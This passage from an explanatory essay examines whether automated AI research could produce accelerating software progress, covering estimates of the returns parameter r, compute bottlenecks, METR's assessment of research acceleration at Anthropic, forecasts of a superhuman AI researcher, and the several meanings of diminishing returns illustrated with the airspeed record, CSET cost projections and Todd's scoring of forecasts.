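and the percentage growth rate of efficiency is r·E^(r−1). As effort accumulates, that rate falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1 and rises if r is above 1.

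| r | Efficiency at time t | Shape | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 + t/2 | Linear | 2 |
| 1 | e^t | Exponential | 1 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t)² | Accelerating, infinite at t = 1 | 0.71 |

The last column is calculated as follows. Doubling efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the number of researchers supplying that effort also doubles each time. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before.

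Eth and Davidson illustrate both sides of the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. In one version, each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, which makes r about 0.63. In the other, it takes 1.5 times as many, which makes r about 1.7.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, r = 0.63 | Months | Papers needed, r = 1.7 | Months |
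|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Returns to research diminish in both versions, since every doubling takes more papers than the last. In the version on the right, however, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into the first eight months. Real software cannot do that, because fixed hardware must limit how far it can improve, and r has to fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Progress would then follow another S-curve, with an unknown ceiling.

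Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took 30 days and r was 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and the efficiency gain would total 32-fold in ten months. Progress would slow to the old pace after about 14 months. If r was 3, the second doubling would take 19 days and the third 12.

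### Estimates of r

While people do the research, r can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a median improvement of 28% a year on large problems. They divide this by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4. They say this estimate warrants particular caution.

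Most of their other estimates come from Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field as its measure of effort.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning under constraints | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these, but the estimates for it range from 0.8 to 2.4. They then raise the estimate to account for two kinds of progress that efficiency figures miss. Better prompting, tools and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, and new software also lets AI do things it could not do before. Each might double r. Their best guess becomes 1 to 4, but they halve this to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was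 growing. These adjustments are judgements, and the final range covers outcomes from linear growth to runaway acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues get a lower figure by counting compute for experiments as part of research effort. They assume that this effort tripled each year, because staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If pretraining efficiency also tripled each year, as a 2024 estimate suggests, r is 1. They cite another estimate that all software improvements together raise efficiency tenfold a year, which would make r 2.1 with the same growth in effort.

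### Experiments, training time and partial automation

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Suppose research effort equals labour^s × compute^(1−s), where s measures how much labour matters. If a company spends its budget efficiently, s equals labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' salaries. If s is a third and the amount of experimentation is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers would raise effort by only 26%, and progress would accelerate only if r was above 3.

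More efficient software could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency allowed twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, both inputs would double and the threshold would return to 1. This depends largely on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early.

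The historical evidence is inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model implied that research labour could largely replace compute, but another, which accounted for experiments growing along with the largest models, implied that it could not.

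Training also adds delay, since a leading model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of any efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, need no long training run.

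AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose two necessary steps each use half the compute. If one no longer needed any, overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend entirely on the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It could happen if AI sped up tasks with quick, clear tests, like making code run faster, while the design of new model architectures continued at its old pace. However, two of these researchers wrote in notes published by METR (2026) that the evidence for these bottlenecks was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

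### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Many improvements in AI software help large models more than small ones. In an invented example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If developers discover the method and then scale up their models, some of the measured gain in software efficiency comes from the extra compute. With compute fixed, that part of the gain would disappear, so historical estimates of r are too high.

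Davidson thinks the error is small because companies probably compare models that are a year or less apart. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 software would have taken 10^26 operations, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company would use the 2026 software to train a model with only 10^25 operations. If matching that smaller model with the 2025 software took 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the true gain would be 2.5-fold.

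With these numbers, which are also made up, a modest correction would lower r by about a quarter, from an estimated 1.4 to about 1.1, or from 1.2 to about 0.9.

Measured differences between scales can be larger. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining software improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If effort tripled each year, r would be 0.37 for small models and 0.83 for the largest. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until someone built more computers. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. If compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit the amount they had.

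### Thorstad's argument

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that there is little reason to expect self-improving AI to become vastly more intelligent than people in a short time. Good ideas get harder to find, as the research on chips shows, and a process with many necessary parts tends to slow to the pace of the slowest one. Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in hardware has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

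Falling research productivity would refute the hypothesis only if returns diminished so quickly that r was below 1, and the estimates do not show that. For chips, productivity fell 18-fold even though the equivalent of r was about 5.

Nobody knows whether the point about linear gains applies to AI's ability to do research. If it did, it would be decisive. Suppose research output rose only with the logarithm of cumulative effort, A = 1 + ln E, while new effort arrived at the rate A. The second doubling of output would take nearly five times as long as the first, and the third nearly 30 times as long as the second. But the linear gains in chess are in Elo, a logarithmic scale, and in Hex, playing strength itself grew faster than compute. Research output could behave more like playing strength than like an Elo rating.

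Thorstad also argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very good evidence. An estimate of 0.5 to 2 for r falls well short of that, but it is equally weak evidence for confidently expecting a slowdown.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct test is whether progress has sped up inside a company that uses AI heavily for research. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

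The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

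METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it notes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

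The visible data also fit more than one explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic released its larger Mythos model, with the same pace of progress before and after. Scores for unreleased models make that harder to believe. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits the data well. If that is right, the jump accounts for part of METR's figure of 1.9.

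The blogger nostalgebraist proposes another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled, perhaps because Anthropic only then got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, each company sped up once, and AI's help with research need not explain either change. This would also account for the lower figure across all developers. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the change in late 2025, so the dispute is mainly about how much of the current pace they explain.

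### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubled pace does not by itself mean that progress will keep accelerating. Let f be the strength of the feedback loop, defined so that a 1% gain in efficiency leads to enough extra research to produce a further gain of f%. That gain leads to another of f²%, and so on. The total is

1 + f + f² + … = 1/(1 − f), if f is below 1.

If people and compute keep growing at a steady rate, efficiency will eventually grow 1/(1 − f) times as fast as it would without the feedback. When f is 0.5, growth is twice as fast but still exponential. When f is 1 or more, the series has no finite sum, and the loop can sustain acceleration by itself. When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, f equals r.

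*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar quantity and draws the same distinction. Progress can be rapid while the loop is too weak to sustain itself, and the loop can become self-sustaining before anyone sees progress accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate f with the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point, so f is about 0.6.

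They expect the fourfold figure to be too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the last five points alone, each of those points would have added 15%, just enough to reach the threshold.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the loop is much weaker. It would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which would put f between 0.1 and 0.2. Naam's reasons include that real research is harder than benchmarks and that companies need exponentially growing resources just to maintain the present pace. If f stayed at 0.2 after AI had taken over all the research, efficiency would follow a very slow power law. Each doubling of efficiency would require a 32-fold increase in cumulative effort and take 16 times as long as the previous doubling.

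Naam published this in September 2026, six weeks before METR's report. Feedback of that strength would speed up research by only 11% to 25%, but METR's figures imply that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. The growth of training compute has not sped up, so software progress must have sped up even more. If software efficiency used to triple each year while training compute grew 4.5-fold, software must now be improving about 2.7 times as fast as before, which corresponds to an f of about 0.6.

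This is close to the estimate from Cunningham and colleagues and well above Naam's. With METR's all-developer figure, f would be about 0.4. The calculation assumes that progress has settled at its new pace, so f could be higher if progress is still speeding up. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, f could be much lower.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, moved its forecasts sharply earlier after METR's report. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if companies do not deliberately slow down. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster in the group who expected this soonest had given it a 50% chance of happening before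 2029.

They use several methods, and most of the dates fall between February 2027 and mid-2028. The latest comes from extending the trend in how much staff say AI helps them. The earliest comes from restricting their existing model of AI progress to simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May makes this forecast later, because it implies that AI's contribution has grown more slowly.

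The methods are not fully independent. Several rely on the same recent rise in Anthropic's scores or on the company's own reports, and the group names METR's assessment as its biggest reason for changing its mind. Even with its most aggressive settings, the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November at less than 4%. The model may have been too cautious, or METR's estimate may be too high. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, likewise says that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

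A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 whether r is above or below 1, since companies are still adding people and chips. The value of r would matter more afterwards. If r were 0.7, automated research would bring a burst of progress that gradually slowed. If r were 1.4, each doubling would take about 18% less time than the one before until progress hit some other limit.

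## Deciding whether to assume diminishing returns

People who expect AI progress to slow often cite diminishing returns. The phrase can refer to at least four different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

### Four claims under one name

- Falling returns to one input: if the other inputs stay fixed, each extra unit of this one adds less than the last.
- Falling returns to scale: even if every input doubles at once, output less than doubles.
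- Slowing over time: each year brings less improvement than the year before.
- A ceiling: no amount of input takes output past a certain level.

Suppose that a system's output depends on two inputs, u and v, through the formula y = (u·v)^0.7.

| Amount of u | Output if v stays at 1 | Output if v grows with u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 18.4 |

Doubling u alone multiplies output by 1.6, so returns to u are diminishing, but doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2.6, so returns to scale are increasing. Output has no ceiling in either column, and whether progress slows over time depends on how fast the inputs grow.

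In pretraining, by contrast, returns to compute fall under the Chinchilla formula even when parameters and data grow together. Progress over time can still be steady if compute grows exponentially.

### The economic law and its conditions

The law of diminishing returns in economics textbooks describes what happens when one input increases while the others stay fixed. John Stuart Mill stated it for farming in *The Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848. He wrote that once agriculture is past an early stage, doubling the labour on a fixed area of land less than doubles the produce "in any given state of agricultural skill and knowledge".

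Mill's evidence for diminishing returns was that farmers use poor land at all. If extra work on the best fields yielded as much as the first work, their owners would farm them harder and undersell everyone else. Similar reasoning applies to training text. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* (2024), suggested that AI developers could license newspaper archives or pay graduate students to write. A company that pays for such text probably finds that training again on the free text would help it less than training on the new text.

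Mill compared the limit on land to an elastic band rather than a wall, because resistance grows long before the band is fully stretched. He also described how the progress of knowledge and invention counteracts diminishing returns. Crop rotation, threshing machines and railways could hold down the cost of food for long periods, even though the law of diminishing returns still applied to each method of farming.

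The law of diminishing returns therefore supports only the claim that returns to one input fall. It doesn't cover growth in all inputs, because it treats land as fixed, and it doesn't predict slowing over time, because skill improves. Returns can fall without a final limit, although Mill believed that land had one.

Support for the law of diminishing returns is weaker than the word "law" suggests, even for one input. *Retrospectives* (Brue, 1993), a history of the idea, finds that many of its supposed proofs were weak and that its proponents rarely offered empirical evidence. By 1996 the economist W. Brian Arthur was writing about increasing returns in business, and *Diminished to Death* in The Wilson Quarterly remarked that economists might have to take the law back.

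### Arguments for the assumption

One argument for assuming diminishing returns is that people take the easy gains first. In the Econlib post, the economist Scott Sumner imagines someone who has fully absorbed ten well-chosen economics books and then reads 100 more. Sumner doubts this person would know even twice as much economics, and he expects a similar pattern when language models train on more text.

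This argument for diminishing returns assumes that the easiest gains are also the largest. The American economist Henry Carey disputed that assumption for farming, arguing that settlers often began on thin hill soils because the rich river bottoms needed draining first. Mill accepted this for newly settled countries, but not for old ones. Similarly, reinforcement learning can do little for a language model that never earns a reward, so its large gains came only after pretraining had produced models that sometimes succeeded.

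Another argument for assuming diminishing returns is that search problems grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a proof takes d steps, with ten possible moves at each. A blind search has to cover 10^d combinations, so ten times the compute extends it by only one step. If a trained model can narrow the ten moves to two, 10^20 attempts cover 66 steps instead of 20, but ten times the compute still adds only about three more. In both cases, the number of steps covered grows logarithmically with compute.

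The number of attempts no longer grows exponentially if the searcher can check each step separately. Finding 20 steps one at a time, with ten options for each, takes at most 200 attempts. The search argument is therefore strong for problems where progress can't be detected until the end, but much weaker for those that can be split into checkable parts.

### Arguments against the assumption

A system on the accelerating part of an S-curve has rising returns. This happened in the board game Hex, where ten times the training compute gave about 18 times the playing strength until play was perfect. Charts with logarithmic axes can make rising returns look more common than they are.

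Inputs can also raise each other's value, as u and v do in the formula above. Shen and colleagues' chess models gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning when they had more pretraining. A developer who tested one input at a time would underestimate the return from increasing both.

The third argument is that better techniques and equipment can offset falling returns. Lu describes a developer that uses the same physical resources, such as electricity, every year while the efficiency of its hardware and software doubles β times a year. After t years, the share of the original reducible loss that remains is

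(1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β·ln 2))^(−κ),

where κ is the exponent of the scaling law. The next table uses 0.178 for κ, the value from the corrected Chinchilla coefficients.

| Years | Loss remaining, no efficiency gains | Loss remaining, efficiency doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 51% |
| 10 | 65% | 27% |
| 20 | 58% | 8% |

Returns to compute are equally poor in both columns, but progress almost stops without efficiency gains, while with them the remaining reducible loss eventually falls by about 12% a year for as long as efficiency keeps doubling. Those doublings take research, and research productivity has been falling in most fields that economists have measured.

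Computer chips show that one source of improvement can take over from another. According to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, smaller transistors drove most of the growth in transistors per chip until about 2005. When that approach began to reach physical limits, many people concluded that Moore's law was ending. But growth continued from 2005 to 2020, mainly because manufacturers made bigger chips.

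### The airspeed record

The airspeed record was broken repeatedly for decades and then stopped rising. Wilbur Wright flew at 61 km/h in 1905. In July 1976 Eldon Joersz and George Morgan flew an SR-71 Blackbird at 3,530 km/h, which is still the record for a crewed jet. Speed had doubled nearly six times in 71 years, or about once every 12 years.

Several kinds of engine produced that rise, and Astral Codex Ten counts three or four generations. Propeller planes with piston engines reached 755 km/h in 1939. Thirty years later, Darryl Greenamyer beat that record by only 3%, flying a modified Bearcat at 777 km/h. By then, jets had passed 3,300 km/h.

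A forecaster in 1939 could have said correctly that propeller planes were near their speed limit, but would have been wrong to conclude the same about aircraft in general. The speed record then stopped rising in 1976 and hasn't changed in the 50 years since, though a forecaster that year who had learned from the earlier mistake might have expected another new engine to continue the trend. If the record had kept doubling every 12 years, it would now be about 63,000 km/h, which is more than a spacecraft needs to escape the Earth's gravity.

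The record stopped at 3,530 km/h, but physics alone does not explain why. The rocket-powered X-15, which competes in a different class, had carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h in 1967. Astral Codex Ten suggests that nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop a faster jet. A forecaster predicting whether a new technique will replace an exhausted one therefore has to ask whether a plausible successor exists and whether anyone will pay for it.

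### The CSET projections

In *Scaling AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2023) estimated the dollar cost of diminishing returns. Lohn took OpenAI's results for GPT models of increasing size on short programming problems, converted training compute into dollars and extended the curve.

| Training budget | Share of programs that work |
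|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million (the assumed cost of GPT-4) | 74% |
| $1 billion | About 80% |
| $1 trillion | Just over 91% |

When Lohn wrote, a system that used GPT-4 with adaptations for programming had already set a record of 94.4% on this benchmark, HumanEval. Lohn estimated that reaching that score through larger training runs alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars. The projection assumes that developers keep using the same technique, so the record doesn't refute it. Lohn concluded that the gains were then coming from inventive use of existing models.

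Lohn also suggested that diminishing returns were already slowing investment. The gap between successive GPT models had roughly doubled each time, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and growth in the compute used for the largest models seemed to have slowed. Another doubling would have put GPT-5 in September 2028, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, less than 900 days after GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

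These figures are consistent with Lohn's reading of the earlier data. Compute for the largest models may well have grown more slowly than in the 2010s, and Anthropic's spending covers much more than training. But the companies kept spending despite falling returns. Lohn's evidence on demand has held up better. The smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models had 25 times as many downloads as the largest, and buyers still use cheaper models for most of their work.

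### The reports of a slowdown in November 2024

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that Orion, a very large new OpenAI model, had not performed as well as the company hoped, and that three leading AI companies were seeing diminishing returns from their new models. Sumner quoted the report as possible support for the view that more data would bring much smaller gains.

Gwern replied on Econlib that returns in AI had always diminished, and that developers had measured the decline in detail and used the resulting power laws to plan their models. Gwern argued that the reports of diminishing returns mattered only if the new models had done worse than those power laws predicted, and makes the same point in a one-line note, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*.

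The reports were too vague to show whether that had happened. Gwern listed several possibilities:

- Training had become unstable.
- The models had trained normally but had not become as good at predicting text as expected.
- They predicted text as well as expected, but their benchmark scores had not improved to match.
- Their scores had improved, but users did not find them more useful.
- The companies had not yet increased compute enough to expect a large gain.

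The last possibility would be consistent with scaling working as predicted. Under the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, ten times the compute removes 34% of the reducible loss and 100 times removes 56%. A model trained with only ten times GPT-4's compute could therefore disappoint people who expected the gain from 100 times, even if its loss matched the prediction exactly. The companies did not publish the losses needed to tell which possibility is correct.

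About five weeks after the Bloomberg report, OpenAI announced o3, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. This gain came largely from inputs other than pretraining, so it provides little evidence about whether returns to pretraining had fallen short. But it shows that AI progress as a whole could continue even if they had.

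Gwern also recalled that between 2020 and 2022, many people wrongly claimed that developers had used up all the available text. The datasets of the time contained a few million books, while Google Books held closer to a few hundred million. Developers could increase their data tenfold or more without relying on repeated text.

### Todd's scoring of forecasts

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

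| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

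Expecting progress to slow only partly explains Todd's error. Todd was also unsure whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, and often chose a number halfway between that pace and the older, slower one. Todd also misjudged how low scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, which is equivalent to going from 10% to about 20%, not 12%. A forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will therefore underestimate progress at the bottom of an S-curve, even without expecting diminishing returns.

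Not all forecasts were too low. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also close on several other tests, although the one for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

These results are evidence against assuming that progress will slow within a year or two. They do not measure returns to compute, because the forecasts were for calendar dates and the companies greatly increased their spending before those dates. Todd could be right about the pace of progress even if Lohn is right about the cost of each further gain.

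### Classifying a new chart

The following six questions separate the different meanings of diminishing returns. Lohn's chart of programming results serves as the example.

1. What does the chart measure, and where does the scale end? OpenAI had each model attempt 23 problems many times, took the logarithm of its success rate on each problem and averaged the results. Lohn converted the average back into a percentage, so the scale ends at 100%. This calculation gives a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when problems differ in difficulty. For success rates of 100% and 25%, the ordinary average is 62.5% and the geometric mean is 50%. The chart therefore understates the share of programs that would work.

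2. Which input grows, and what stays fixed? The input is the training budget, which pays for larger models and the compute to train them. Lohn assumes that there is enough data and keeps the price of compute and the training technique fixed. The chart can show returns to a larger training effort as a whole, but not returns to parameters or data alone.

3. How much does each extra unit add? Between $10 million and $100 million, each extra million dollars adds about 0.11 percentage points. Between $100 million and $1 billion, it adds about 0.007 points. Returns per dollar are falling steeply, whatever the chart's axes make the curve look like.

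4. Which curve fits, and how far do the data go? Between the first two budgets, the negative logarithm of the score falls by about a third. If it kept falling by a third for each tenfold increase, a trillion-dollar model would score about 94%. Lohn's lower figure of 91% implies a fitted ceiling of roughly 95%. The most expensive model in the data cost $100 million, so the trillion-dollar estimate lies four powers of ten beyond it.

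5. Does anything besides the fit support the ceiling? Nothing in Lohn's evidence does. A perfect programmer should solve all 23 problems unless some of the tests are faulty. With a different fitted curve, the ceiling could easily be 100%.

6. What else will change over time? Technique had already changed when Lohn wrote. On the full benchmark, GPT-4 scored 67% by itself and 94.4% with the best adaptations. That gain of 27 points is larger than the 17 points that Lohn's curve gives for a ten-thousandfold increase in budget, although the two sets of problems differ. Spending has also grown, and AI systems now help to develop new techniques.

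Lohn's chart is good evidence that returns to the training budget fall when technique stays the same. It does not measure returns to a single input, it is not a reason to expect progress to slow over time, and its ceiling comes only from the fitted curve. A developer could reasonably use it to estimate the score of a similar model with ten times the budget, but the trillion-dollar estimate is little more than a guess.
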